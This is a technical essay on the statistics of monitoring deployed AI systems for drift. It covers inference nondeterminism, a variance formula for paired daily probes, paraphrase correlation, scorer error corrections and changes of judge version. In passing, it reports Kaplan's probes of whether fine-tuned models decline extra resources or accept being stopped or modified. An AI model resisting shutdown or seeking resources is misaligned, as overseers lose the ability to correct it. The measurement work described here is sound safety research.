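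An older explanation held that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reject this as the main cause, because the usual computation contains no step where the finishing order would matter. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, explains that the same batch can give the same result every time, but a user can't control which batch a request joins. Course slides from UNC Charlotte report that in the lab's own test, 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. After the team made the computation independent of batch size, all 1,000 matched.

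The numerical differences are tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much the probability of the top-ranked token varied in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two or four GPUs, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in BF16, a common number format with few significant digits, and under 0.1 points in FP16, which keeps more digits. Such differences usually don't change which token ranks first. But when two tokens are nearly tied, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. The score may still stay the same, since an answer can be correct with "that" in place of "the".

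How much rounding matters depends on how the monitor works. Chauvin and colleagues, whose hourly tracker reads token probabilities, note that at temperatures above 0 the random choice of words produces far more variation than numerical differences do. Rounding therefore adds little to the scatter when the company asks its 200 questions at the normal temperature. It matters more to a monitor that expects identical text at temperature 0 or reads probabilities directly. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks in August 2025, the token probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

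At temperature 0, small differences can also add up to large ones in a benchmark score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work in which infrastructure differences alone caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random choice of words. The server operator has to make the computation independent of batch size, and a company that rents access to a model cannot do this itself.

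Within one run, batch effects differ from request to request and mostly average out, so they belong to repeatability. An effect that shifts every answer the same way on a busy afternoon or on one type of chip would not average out, and would belong to reproducibility. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that numerical shifts in token probabilities also affect performance above temperature 0, but it is unclear how much they change an ordinary daily score.

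### The variance of a paired difference

A single formula can combine these sources. Suppose the company puts the same n questions to a system on two days, k times each, and subtracts the first day's average from the second's. A question that is always hard lowers both averages equally, so its difficulty cancels out. What remains is

variance of the difference = 2w/(nk) + d/n + 2s

Here w is the average within-question variance. The company divides it by the nk answers it collects each day and counts it twice, because chance affects both readings. The letter d measures how much the change varies between questions. If the system has got worse at refunds but not at deliveries, the measured fall depends on how many refund questions are in the set. Finally, s is the variance between sessions, which comes from anything that moves all the answers in a run up or down together, such as a different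 server.

As before, the detection limit is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the square root of this variance. An example is a monitor with n = 200, w = 0.10, d = 0.02 and s = 0. These values suit a system noisier than the chatbot, perhaps one with a success rate of 80%, since w cannot exceed 0.09 when 90% of answers are acceptable. With one answer per question, the variance is 0.0010 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, the standard error is 3.3 points and the detection limit is about 9.3 points. With ten answers per question, the first term falls to 0.0001 and the limit to 4.0 points. With a hundred, the limit falls only to 2.9 points, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from d.

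If readings also shift between sessions with a standard deviation of 1 point, then s is 0.0001, and with ten answers per question the limit rises from 4.0 points to 5.6. Even with an unlimited number of questions, the session term alone would leave a limit of 4.0 points.

The company can reduce the session term by using more sessions. If it asks each question once in each of ten sessions, instead of ten times in one, it still collects 2,000 answers but divides 2s by ten. The limit falls from 5.6 points to about 4.2 if the sessions' errors are independent. Errors that last for days would reduce this benefit. Spreading the sessions over ten days would delay the result, so it's better to spread them over different hours and servers where possible. Comparing one session with a baseline averaged over thirty sessions, instead of with a single earlier session, also lowers the limit, from 5.6 points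 to about 4.5.

| Source of noise | Type | Term | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Repeatability | w | More answers or more questions |
| Batch effects that differ between requests | Repeatability | w | More answers, or software unaffected by batch size |
| Choice of questions | Neither, while the probe set stays fixed | d | More separate questions |
| Paraphrases that change together | Neither, while the probe set stays fixed | d | More separate questions, not more paraphrases |
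| Server, date or load affecting a whole run | Reproducibility | s | More sessions |
| An agent's surroundings | Repeatability if they vary between tasks, reproducibility if they vary between runs | w or s | Frozen copies of the surroundings, or more sessions |

A null test does not measure d, because if the system has not changed, the change on every question is zero and so is its variance. The alarm level therefore depends on w and s, while d limits how well the company can measure a real change across the wider range of questions its customers ask.

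This is Miller's formula with a session term added. In his example, where ten answers per question reduced the detection limit from 13.2 points to 7.5, d is 1/9, more than five times the value used here. He was comparing two different models, which tend to do badly on different questions. With d that large, even unlimited answers per question would leave a limit of 6.6 points. A system should differ much less from its own recent past, so repeated answers should help a drift monitor more than they help someone choosing between two suppliers.

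Wang found evidence for this in more than 100,000 pairs of models. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to pass a 5% significance test that treats their scores as independent. Pairing the questions or averaging many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points. These are critical levels, so the detection limits are about 1.4 times as large.

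One of Wang's examples more closely resembles drift. He used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same saved model. The standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from randomness in the answers, so averaging 36 answers to each question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size. In the formula, d was about 1/36 of 2w, compared with a tenth in the worked example above. All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and he had not yet examined whether the pattern holds for other kinds of evaluation. His analysis also leaves out the correlation between related questions.

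### Paraphrases and other related questions

In the formula, n is the number of separate questions, but paraphrases add less information than new questions do. If every pair of m answers has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent. Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. If ρ is 0.4, six paraphrases have a design effect of 3, so they give as much information as two independent questions. Twelve would give as much as 2.2 independent questions, and no number of paraphrases would give more than 2.5 would.

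Miller measured how much grouped questions affect the standard error in existing benchmarks, using Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he didn't. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference was only 10%. Because the effect varies this much, a company has to measure the correlation in its own probe set instead of assuming a standard correction.

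For a drift monitor, the correlation that matters is between changes in the answers. Six paraphrases of a hard question may all score badly, but if they score equally badly on both days, pairing removes the effect. Kaplan's results fit this account. The design effect was 0.9 in a comparison where he found no drift, so treating the replies as independent would have done no harm there, but it was 3.0 where the drift was largest. When a model changes, it tends to change on all the paraphrases of a question together.

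Ignoring the grouping is therefore unlikely to cause many false alarms when conditions are steady, but it makes the size of a real drift look more certain than it is. Kaplan deals with this by resampling his 30 questions. He draws 30 at random, allowing repeats, includes all the paraphrases of each one, and recalculates the drift. He does this 10,000 times to see how much the result depends on which questions he happened to write.

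A test with very few questions has the same weakness however often each one is asked. An evaluation of misaligned behaviour by Betley and colleagues, mentioned by Kaplan, has eight questions. With d at 0.02 as before, eight questions would leave a detection limit of 14 points even with unlimited replies. Grouping also increases the number of replies needed to detect changes in rare behaviours. With a design effect of 3, detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 12,000 replies per sample instead of 4,000.

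### Servers, days and test set-ups

The session variance s is the hardest of the three terms to measure, because it appears only in the totals and each session gives only one total. The company can estimate w in one morning by asking each question several times. Wang shows that it should calculate this estimate question by question rather than by comparing the totals of a few complete runs. In his simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate from totals was about 500 times as erratic as the estimate from individual questions.

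Within-question noise alone should give the chatbot's daily readings a standard error of 1.6 points. If its readings over thirty days have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the excess suggests a session standard deviation of about 1 point, since 1.9² − 1.6² is roughly 1. But a chatbot with no session noise would show at least that much scatter in about 6% of such months. A month of daily readings is therefore barely enough to detect session noise that would raise the detection limit from 4.0 points to 5.6 in the worked example. A slow drift during the month would also add to the scatter, and the company could mistake it for session noise.

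Messing studied the choices an evaluator makes once and then leaves alone, such as the wording of a prompt or the model that judges the answers. His corrected standard errors include the uncertainty from these choices. The usual standard errors omit it, and in his safety and political-ideology examples they were 53 to 70% smaller. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, he replaced the voters with one judge model and one prompt. As matches were added, the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the result of that one set-up, and at 2,000 matches they contained the reference value only 78% of the time.

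A drift monitor should not multiply its standard errors by two or three on this evidence. If the judge is always 5 points too strict, that error cancels when readings from two days are compared. It may not cancel if someone changes the set-up between readings. Messing found that four wordings of the same instructions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. An engineer who reworded the probe's instructions could therefore shift every later reading by more than a point without changing the model.

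AI agents, which carry out tasks through tools such as a web browser or a command line, have more set-up to keep constant, including the *harness*, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs it step by step. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Some harnesses suited some models better than others, which shifted scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which count only the variation between repeated attempts, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, while Messing's wider intervals separated none.

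Whether a change of harness counts as noise depends on what the company wants to monitor. The harness is part of the product in a coding assistant such as Claude Code, so a fault in it affects users just as a fault in the model does. If the company built the harness only for testing, a change in readings caused by updating it is measurement error and could look like drift.

An agent's surroundings can vary as well. Suppose the company's chatbot can now look up orders in a live database. A few missing records would make a few tasks fail, which resembles ordinary within-question noise. But if the whole database is slow one morning, many tasks time out together, and the daily score falls even though the model hasn't changed. Testing against a frozen copy of the database would remove both kinds of noise. It would also hide any real problem the agent has with the live database, so the company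 may want to run a few live tasks as well.

### Kaplan's null tests and detection limits

Kaplan's instrument, described in a single-author preprint in October 2026, is the fullest worked example of these ideas applied to drift. He tested it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and produced the drift himself by fine-tuning them. He did not test any closed models or providers' updates. His figures show what a careful design can achieve under favourable conditions, and a company monitoring a commercial service may not match them.

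The instrument has three sets of questions. The self-interest set consists of Kaplan's questions about declining extra resources. The oversight set is the same size and tests whether a model accepts being stopped or modified. The third set is the 35 harmful requests, which come from a public benchmark and have no paraphrases. Each configuration (a model version with particular settings) answered all three sets twice at a temperature of 0.7.

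Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight sets because they had changed most in a preliminary run on seven types of behaviour. The largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate, so he wrote new questions before measuring again. After harmful fine-tuning, self-interest answers had fallen by about 18 points in the preliminary run, and they fell by 12 on the new questions. The preliminary estimate had a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 30 points, so the two results are compatible. A company that notices a fall in one of its many signals can check it with fresh questions.

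The two sets of answers from each configuration provide the null tests. At the 5% level, about two of 40 comparisons should show a difference by chance. Kaplan found two on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. Chance could also explain the average self-interest difference of 0.6 points, because if single comparisons typically differ by 3 points, the average of 40 will typically be about half a point from zero. These results rule out a badly miscalibrated instrument, but they don't establish its false-alarm rate precisely, since two alarms in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 17%.

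Kaplan then split the variability of six self-interest comparisons by source. The models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96% of it and the scorer for 2 to 16%. The remainder, up to 25%, came from drift that differed between questions, which corresponds to d. This share was zero in the comparison without detectable drift and largest in the one with the most drift. He concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would.

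In Messing's safety data, differences between three judge models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 17%. This doesn't contradict Kaplan's result, which measured repeatability by scoring the same replies twice with one unchanged scorer. Messing compared different judges, which shows how much scores could shift if a monitor replaced its scorer.

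Kaplan's detection limits ranged from about 3 to 23 points, depending on both the model and the type of question. The table gives the limits in percentage points, and the percentages in its first column are the share of harmful answers in the medical advice used for fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning on, 75% and 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
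| Qwen with reasoning off, 25% and 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen with reasoning off, 0% and unmodified | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, 0% and unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The formula gives similar figures for the harmful requests. With 35 questions, two answers to each and a refusal rate of about 80%, w could be as high as 0.16. The detection limit would then be about 19 points, even with d and s at zero. The limit for Qwen with reasoning on is 3 points because its answers barely vary. A signal that steady may be slow to respond to a change in the model, as Kaplan found when he switched the reasoning off.

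He also checked whether repeating the fine-tuning on the same data, with a different random starting point, gave the same drift. With reasoning on, the two fully harmful versions of Qwen fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points. The two versions of Llama fell by 31 and 25 points, a wider gap but still within their margins of error. A company that retrains its model every month should expect some variation from the training, even if the data have not changed.

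Of Kaplan's results, the shifts of up to 3 points between servers are the most relevant to long-term monitoring, but the evidence for them is thin. In one comparison, the unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later server than on the first, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.6 points. Some replies answered the wrong question, for example by describing the user's situation instead of the model's. When Kaplan excluded those replies, the difference shrank to 0.3 points, well within the noise. The 3 points are therefore better treated as a safety margin than as a measurement of s. Kaplan treats them this way and does not interpret differences of that size between servers as drift.

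He advises running the old and new versions twice each on the same server, which removes most of the session term. A company can do this if it has kept both versions, but a customer of an online service usually cannot, because the provider may already have replaced the old version, leaving only readings from other days and other machines.

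## Errors and changes in the scorer

Scoring mistakes make a real change look smaller than it is, and if they become more or less frequent, an unchanged system appears to drift. A larger probe set can make up for the first effect but not the second.

### How misclassification shrinks a change

Suppose the company also wants to track a rare fault: answers that promise a refund the customer isn't entitled to. A scorer flags each answer that seems to contain one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of faulty answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound answers it leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard equation for the rate such a scorer reports. If θ is the true fault rate,

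measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the rate of flags when there are no faults at all. It is the same before and after a change in θ, so

measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

The multiplier, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags answers at random.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, J is 0.88. If the true fault rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises from 2.88% to 3.76%, an increase of less than a third. Detecting the doubling 80% of the time would take about 2,300 answers per period with a perfect scorer and about 6,500 with this one, according to the sample-size formula for two independent samples.

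Most of the extra answers are needed because of false positives. Among 6,500 answers with a true fault rate of 1%, the scorer catches about 58 of the 65 faults but wrongly flags about 129 sound answers. Eliminating these false positives would reduce the number of answers needed to about 2,600, whereas catching every fault would reduce it only to about 5,500. For a rare fault, the company may therefore gain most by having a person check the flagged answers. The shrinkage in the measured change matters less for common behaviour. With the same error rates, a 6-point fall in the chatbot's share of acceptable answers would appear as a 5.3-point fall.

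One scorer in Kaplan's study labelled medical advice as safe or harmful. On answers to 200 questions from the dataset's own harmful and correct sets, it caught 77% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones, so J was about 0.77. After the Qwen model was trained on fully harmful data, and with reasoning off, the scorer labelled its advice harmful on 54% of new questions. If the scorer caught the same share of Qwen's harmful answers, the true figure was about 70%.

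### Correcting the measured rate

Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A measured rate of 3.76% becomes (0.0376 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 2%. This removes the bias, but dividing by J increases the change and its standard error by the same factor, so the company still needs 6,500 answers per period.

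The correction adds uncertainty because the company has to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have labelled. Suppose people identify 200 sound answers and the scorer wrongly flags four of them. The estimated specificity is 98%, but the true value could plausibly be between 95% and 99.5%. The uncertainty in specificity alone gives the corrected fault rate a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, while the 6,500 scored answers contribute only about 0.3. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the human labels between faulty and sound answers to make the final interval as narrow as possible. When the fault is rare, most of the labels should go to sound answers.

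Small calibration sets can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on a film catalogue from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 96.8% from 94 examples and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. With three errors in 94, the true cut-off could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

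*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when J is small. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the correction, at a J of about 0.44, with a method that uses the scorer's numerical scores instead of yes-or-no labels. The numerical method gave intervals about nine times narrower, but its estimates were off by up to 14 points when the calibration set had a different mix of good and bad answers from the test set. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within 0.7 points on average. Drift changes that mix of answers, so a monitor using the numerical method would need fresh calibration data.

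A company that only wants to know whether the rate has changed can compare the uncorrected readings. If it corrects both periods with the same error rates, any mistake in the estimated specificity cancels, and the corrected change is the measured change divided by J. The correction then changes the estimated size of the drift but not the evidence that it happened.

If the scorer's error rates may differ between the two sets of answers, each set needs its own correction, which makes the result much less certain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two experimental conditions separately reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2. The interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

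### When a scorer's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a drift monitor doesn't need a scorer more capable than the system it tests, because the scorer's biases cancel in the comparison as long as they are the same before and after the change. In the equation, false positives do cancel because they add the same amount to both readings, but the measured change is still only J times the true change.

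He also points out that his null tests give a result of zero whatever errors the scorer makes. But the system never changes in a null test, so the test cannot show whether the scorer makes the same errors after the system changes. The table shows how much this matters in the refund example.

| Situation | True fault rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.88% |
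| Fault rate doubles | 2% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 3.76% |
| New scorer wrongly flags 3% of sound answers | 1% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 3.87% |
| Fault rate doubles, but the scorer misses all the additional faults | 2% | 0.45 | 0.98 | 2.86% |

A scorer update that lowers specificity by one point raises the reading more than a doubling of the fault rate does. A change in the chatbot's style can have the same effect without any update to the scorer. For example, if the chatbot starts expressing more sympathy in replies about refunds, the scorer may mistake some of those replies for promises.

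Studies disagree about how much style affects language models used as scorers (*judges*). In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured a resulting bias of 0.55 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for MiniMax's judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice. These are different tests, and a judge may show no general preference for long answers but still react to a particular kind of padding. A drifting system could also introduce a change in style that neither study tested.

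Offsetting errors are another risk. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, so the overall rate it measured was only 4 points too low. If a change in the answers removed only the false positives, the measured rate would fall by another 4 points even though the true rate had not changed.

The replies that misunderstood Kaplan's questions accounted for most of the apparent difference between servers. They also affected other results, because his scorer put them in one of the normal categories. Excluding them left his main results intact but weakened some marginal ones. For example, with reasoning off, fine-tuning on correct advice had seemed to improve Qwen's self-interest answers by 5 points, but without the confused replies the gain was 2.5 points, which was within the noise.

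The last row of the table shows a change that the scorer misses. Scoring more answers would not reveal it, since the measured rate barely moves. A finer scale may not help either. Kaplan had a second judge rate replies from 1 to 7, but with reasoning on, 97% of the replies from the model trained on correct advice scored 7. The ratings could not show improvement among those replies, and they missed the same hidden drift as the two-way labels.

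### Scoring the same answers again

A judge's average score can be steady even when many of its individual scores change between runs. In *ListQA* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times, at a temperature of 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score every time, and the average for each model varied by no more than 0.17 points out of 100.

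*MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, gave a less reassuring result. GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for the averages were 0.9 to 2.1 points wide, about the same as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. The number of items probably explains much of the difference, since random scoring errors make an average of 200 items vary nearly seven times as much as an average of 9,045. The company's daily probe, with 200 questions, is closer to MÖVE.

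Norman and colleagues ran the broadest test of repeatability, with about 541,000 judgments. They had 16 judges repeat the same comparisons three to five times at temperature 0. Average repeatability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations labelled with human preferences, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. Scores therefore tend to be noisier when answers are harder to judge.

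High repeatability does not make a judge accurate. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability on MT-Bench, the highest in the study, yet it favoured one of the two answer positions about 69% of the time. Norman and colleagues collected all their data within five weeks and did not measure whether the judges stayed the same over longer periods.

Taking the majority of a judge's repeated votes on each answer reduces random flips but not mistakes that recur across votes. In Yang and colleagues' tests on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Combining different judges also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

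### New versions of a judge

Replacing a judge can change scores far more than rerunning it does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave old and new versions of three open judges the same 348 research proposals to score. They fixed the weights of each version, so neither the proposals nor an unannounced update could explain a difference in scores.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation of the scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a small reference set, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool, which was within the noise. Mistral-Small 3.2 was more lenient on average than version 3.1, but it also gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its final score was no longer informative, though it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from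 flawed ones. On code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad, so a company needs to test a new judge on the kind of output the company produces.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in judges that scored essays. It tested the prediction that an update might alter a judge's strictness while leaving its agreement score equivalent. Strictness changed in all five cases, but agreement also clearly changed in four. Agreement rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, then fell by more between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. All the judges ran on a hosted platform, so the study cannot separate the effects of new weights from those of new serving software.

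Yang and colleagues found smaller differences between successive MiniMax releases. On three sets of paired answers, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. This is compatible with the other two studies, because a judge can become stricter about every answer without changing which of two answers it prefers. Similar accuracy on paired comparisons therefore does not show that two judges are interchangeable for monitoring average scores or pass rates.

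### Telling a changed scorer from a changed system

The simplest precaution is to freeze the scorer's version, prompt and settings. A company that runs an open model itself can keep the same weights, but the provider of a hosted judge may still change the serving software or retire the version. A frozen scorer may also make different errors on new kinds of answers.

Rescoring stored outputs tests the scorer directly. If the company scores last month's answers again today and the average shifts, the chatbot cannot be the cause, because the answers are the same. This needs no human labels and little data. With a scorer as repeatable as Kaplan's, which gave 98.5% of replies the same label twice, rescoring 600 answers could detect a shift of about 1.5 points 80% of the time. But the company cannot tell from a shift which set of labels is more accurate, and a steady average is weak evidence of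 how the scorer handles answers unlike the stored ones. New errors can also offset each other and leave the average unchanged, so the company should count label changes in each direction.

A reference set with human labels shows whether the scorer has become more or less accurate. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that uses such a set. At regular intervals, the current scorer rescores a randomly chosen reference item, and the monitor tracks the gap between the new score and the fixed human label. If that gap triggers an alarm before the main quality alarm, or within a set number of steps after it, the monitor attributes the drift to the scorer. If only the main alarm sounds, it attributes the drift to the system.

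Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised scores by roughly 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset, which contained summaries. It did better on the summaries because the stricter prompt moved those scores further, which triggered the reference alarm sooner.

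The method has two gaps. If the system and the judge change at about the same time, the verdict is always "judge", so the company could overlook a real decline. If the chatbot adopts a style that misleads an unchanged judge, the reference items' scores don't change and the verdict is "system", which is correct even though the chatbot's quality may not have changed. Adding recent answers to the reference set would reduce this second problem, provided the company tracks old and new items separately.

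The results for Gemma suggest that a reference set can exaggerate a shift if its items are unusually good or bad. The set also inherits any mistakes in the human labels.

When the company has to replace its scorer, it can run the old and new versions side by side on the same current answers. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on reference items. The first check is whether the new scorer still separates good items from bad. If it doesn't, they advise against using it. The second is whether its ranking differs from the old scorer's by more than repeat scoring would explain. If it does, the company should rescore its old outputs. If only the average has moved, the company can adjust for the difference. Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the thresholds then gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of scorers.

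An adjustment based on the average difference between two scorers may not stay accurate. Zhang and Yang found that the new Gemma judge was stricter than the old one at some levels of quality and more lenient at others. An offset measured while the chatbot is doing well could therefore be wrong after its quality declines. Running two scorers side by side also doesn't show which is more accurate unless there are human labels to compare them with.

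### Combining automatic scores with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many automatic scores with a few human labels, and it remains valid when the scorer is biased. In the form that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, the estimate is

human average on labelled answers + λ × (scorer's average on the other answers − scorer's average on labelled answers)

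The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the scorer. Suppose people label a random 200 of the chatbot's live answers one week and find 90% acceptable. The scorer accepts 87% of the same answers and 88% of another 2,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 90 + (88 − 87), or 91%. If people and the scorer disagree on 4% of answers, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. Reaching 1.6 points without the scorer would take about 160 more human labels.

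If the company labels a fresh random sample each week, a scorer update shifts both of the scorer's averages by about the same amount, so the shifts largely cancel. Reusing last month's labels and scores would remove this protection.

The gain is smaller for rare faults. In the refund example, with a true fault rate of 1%, the scorer is wrong about 2% of all answers, so its mistakes outnumber the faults. Setting λ to 1 would make the estimate noisier than one based on human labels alone. The best λ is about 0.3, which lowers the variance by only about 27% even with unlimited automatic scores.

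Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to test whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit when the judge is imperfect. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate from a small set of human labels. They then convert the limit into the failure rate the judge would report at that limit, and lower the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

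For example, if the limit is 25% and the judge has the error rates from the refund example, the measured failure rate would be 24% for a system exactly at the limit. Suppose the company has 10,000 automatic scores and 100 human labels, 25 of which mark failures. To keep the chance of passing an unsafe system at about 5%, the company can pass a system only if its measured rate is below 20.8%. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, a rate below 23.3% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate these error rates the "oracle gap".

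In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the method passed more of the safe systems than human labels alone when the judge was accurate. Prediction-powered inference usually did even better, though it gives less information about what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using in their test. By that condition, the judge in this example helps to show that a true rate of 20% is below 25%, but human labels alone are better for showing that 1% is below 2%. The result for 1% is only a rough guide, because their approximations are less reliable for rare failures.

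A small labelling budget is not enough for early detection with either method. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a software tutorial, simulates an assistant whose answers receive 100 judge scores and 20 human labels a week. The true rate of invented answers starts at 28% and begins to climb after week 15. The monitor, which tests whether the rate is above 30%, raises its alarm in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. The alarm is late partly because the monitor averages over every week since the start.

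### When the scorer adds little noise

The scorer accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons. Removing that share would have lowered his detection limits by at most about 8%, for example from 3.2 points to 2.9. This is good evidence that he was right to spend effort on more questions, but his set-up helped keep the scorer's share small. The scorer ran at temperature 0, and for the self-interest and oversight questions it had a separate prompt for each question that listed the possible kinds of answer. The models being tested ran at temperature 0.7, so their answers varied much more.

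The scorer's share of the noise was highest where Qwen reasoned before answering and its answers barely varied. The scorer could account for much more of the noise in a system that runs at temperature 0 or whose answers are hard to judge.

Kaplan's calculation also attributes noise to the scorer only when a label changes on rereading the same reply. If the scorer makes the same mistake every time it reads a particular reply, the label changes only when the model writes something different, so the calculation attributes the resulting noise to the model. In the refund example, more than two-thirds of the flags at baseline are false positives, but rescoring might not reveal any of them. A better scorer could then improve the monitor far more than the current scorer's measured share of the noise suggests.

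His checks of accuracy were smaller than his check of repeatability. In a sample of 60 replies, the scorer agreed with reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position, but one reviewer was an AI assistant and the human reviewer labelled only 20 replies. None of these checks covers a change of scorer, and using 20,000 questions instead of 200 would not reduce the shift that Li measured between two Gemini judges.

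## Which signals respond to a small change

The chatbot's monitor reduces every answer to one of two labels and can reliably detect only a fall of about 6 points in a day. Other signals react to much smaller changes. For example, the probability a model assigns to a single word can shift after an update that no customer would notice. A company therefore has to judge a signal by its *sensitivity*, which is how far a small change moves it relative to its normal noise, and by whether the movement matters to users or to safety.

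### Task scores and the prime-number dispute

Even a very large change in a task score can be ambiguous, although the score counts how often the system does what users want. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and told the model to think step by step before saying whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the two versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

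Chance cannot explain changes this large. But critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that the results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. In the study's first version every number was prime, so a model that always answered "composite" would have scored zero however good its arithmetic was. The later version added composite numbers, and the June GPT-4 labelled nearly 99% of the numbers composite. Labelling almost every number composite gives a score of about 50% on a balanced set, whether or not the model can recognise a prime.

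GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, which suggests that it had stopped writing out its reasoning. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its success had depended on the written steps. On a second arithmetic task, accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, as the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10.

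The balanced test answers part of the criticism, because a model that always gave the same answer could not have scored 84% on it. Anyone who sent the same prompt in both months also got worse answers in June. But the results don't show that the June model had lost the ability to test for primes, since it hardly ever attempted the steps.

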